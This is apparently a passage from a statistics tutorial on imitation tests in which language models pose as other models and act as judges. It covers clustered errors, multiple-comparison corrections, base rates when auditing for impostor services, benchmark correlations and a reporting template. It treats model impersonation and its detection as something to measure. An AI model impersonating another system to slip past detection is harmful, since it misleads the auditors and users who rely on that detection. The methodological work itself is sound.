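All these calculations assume that the verdicts are independent. Verdicts on replies to the same prompt often aren't, because a prompt that exposes the imitator once will probably do so again. If each prompt has m verdicts with correlation ρ, the variance of an acceptance rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. On one measure ρ was 0.266, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 396 independent ones.

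The usual remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that they were more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Verdicts by the same person also form a group, as do verdicts on the same pair of texts. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept all 16 judgments of each pair together when they resampled their data to estimate uncertainty.

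Having the target and the imitator answer the same prompts can also make a comparison more precise, because a prompt that makes the judge suspicious lowers both acceptance rates, and much of its effect cancels out. Suppose a judge gives one verdict on each model's answer to every prompt, and the two verdicts differ on 20% of prompts. The standard error of the advantage is then ½√(0.2/n) for n prompts, so about 125 prompts are enough for the test that otherwise needed 310 conversations per source.

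More verdicts from one distinguisher can't show how other distinguishers would do. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate has a wider margin of error because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. The GTT has thousands of conversations, but a claim about language models as judges in general rests on a sample of only nine distinguishers.

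Comparing many pairs also produces false discoveries. The GTT has 72 pairs of different models. If no distinguisher could detect any imitator, tests at the 5% level would still produce between three and four false discoveries on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one comparison was significant in 19% of simulations. Independent tests would have given 26%, but comparisons that share a model tend to give false positives together. The GTT has the same kind of dependence. All eight of Opus's advantages are calculated from the same 39 acceptances in 40 conversations, so chance error in that result would shift them all.

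The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, for each pair in the GTT. With 25 conversations per source, this widens the worst-case interval from ±0.14 to ±0.24. Holm's method is less strict: it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/72, the next with 0.05/71 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after correction by either method.

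Mitropolsky and colleagues didn't correct their intervals for multiple comparisons. When they reworded the instructions, one of nine comparisons changed significantly. Opus's rejections of GPT-5.4 rose from 0 of 40 to 3 of 20. With nine independent tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is 37%, so the change may not be real.

An equivalence claim that an imitator passes against all five judges on a panel needs no correction, because the imitator has to pass all five tests. A correction is needed if someone searches the 72 pairs for the best imitation and then claims that it passes. With that correction, GPT-5.4's imitation of Opus would fail, because the upper limit for the advantage is 0.09.

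### When impostors are rare

Most experiments use equal numbers of real targets and imitations, but an auditor checking real services may meet very few impostors. If 1% of 10,000 services are impostors, a test that detects 90% of impostors and falsely accuses 5% of honest services would flag 90 impostors and 495 honest services.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impostors** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
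| **Honest services** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. If half the services were impostors, about 95% of the same test's alarms would be correct. Clearance is much more informative, since only 10 of the 9,415 cleared services are impostors.

Testing the flagged services a second time, with the same error rates, would raise the share of alarms that are correct to 77%, assuming the two tests make independent errors. The same judge rereading the same text would mostly repeat its first verdict.

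When impostors are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most, and small experiments estimate it imprecisely. Opus rejected 1 of 40 real copies and 22 of 40 imitations by Gemini. If 1% of its partners were Gemini, about 18% of its alarms would be correct at those rates. But the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.4% to 13%, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 56%. Experimenters who plan to use a distinguisher for auditing should therefore devote most of their trials to real copies.

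### Does good imitation show general ability?

The GTT's ranking resembles those of standard benchmarks even though the GTT has no fixed questions, which Mitropolsky and colleagues call their most surprising finding. This table compares their scores with ranks on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

| Model | Turing Score | Rank as imitator | Rank as distinguisher | Rank on the index |
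|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.747 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.729 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.656 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.571 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.471 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.454 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.445 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The rank correlation between the Turing Score and the index is 0.97. For imitation success alone it is 0.73, mostly because of the three weakest models. Among the other six it is only 0.09, so imitation success is almost no guide to which of them is more capable. The Turing Score's correlation among those six is still 0.89, partly because GPT-5.4, which ranks first as an imitator and sixth as a distinguisher, averages out to third.

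An imitator's ability to solve problems probably has some effect on whether it is detected, because a distinguisher can set a problem that the target would solve and the imitator can't. But distinguishers asked about substance without also asking about identity or style in only 7% of the GTT conversations that included any questioning. An imitator can also do badly because it knows little about the target or admits to pretending.

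Tests with human targets give stronger reasons for doubt. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 study, people took GPT-4 for human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on its instructions. ELIZA scored 22%, slightly above the 20% for the best version of GPT-3.5, and some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI. Judges mostly explained their verdicts by citing language style or social and emotional traits, and seldom cited knowledge or reasoning.

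Mitropolsky and colleagues accept that agreement with benchmarks doesn't show that the GTT measures a single underlying quantity such as general intelligence. A more demanding check would use many models of similar ability, score questions about style separately from questions about substance, and test whether the results predict performance on a new benchmark better than a model's size and release date do.

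### A reporting template

A short report can contain everything a reader needs to judge a result. The right-hand column shows the template filled in for GPT-5.4's imitation of Opus in the GTT.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Imitator, target, distinguisher and margin | GPT-5.4, without a specimen, keeps Opus's advantage at recognising Opus below 0.05 |
| **Budget** | Turns, message length and model settings | Up to 40 questions, no limit on message length, default settings |
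| **Acceptance rates** | Counts for real targets and imitations | 39 of 40 and 40 of 40 |
| **Separability** | Best classifier's accuracy and its amount of text | Not measured |
| **Calibration** | Differences that the distinguisher can detect | Rejected 25 of 25 imitations by Ministral, 24 of 25 by Qwen and 22 of 40 by Gemini; no graded scale |
| **Controls** | Conditions that rule out other explanations | Reworded instructions: accepted 20 of 20 real copies and 17 of 20 imitations; no run without questions of style |
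| **Uncertainty** | Interval, dependence and number of comparisons | −0.06 to 0.03, or −0.02 to 0.18 with reworded instructions; one of 72 pairs; margin chosen after the experiment |

Singh also recommends publishing the result for every item. For an imitation test, this means releasing each transcript with its verdict, so others can run a better classifier on the same text and measure the separability that the original test did not capture.
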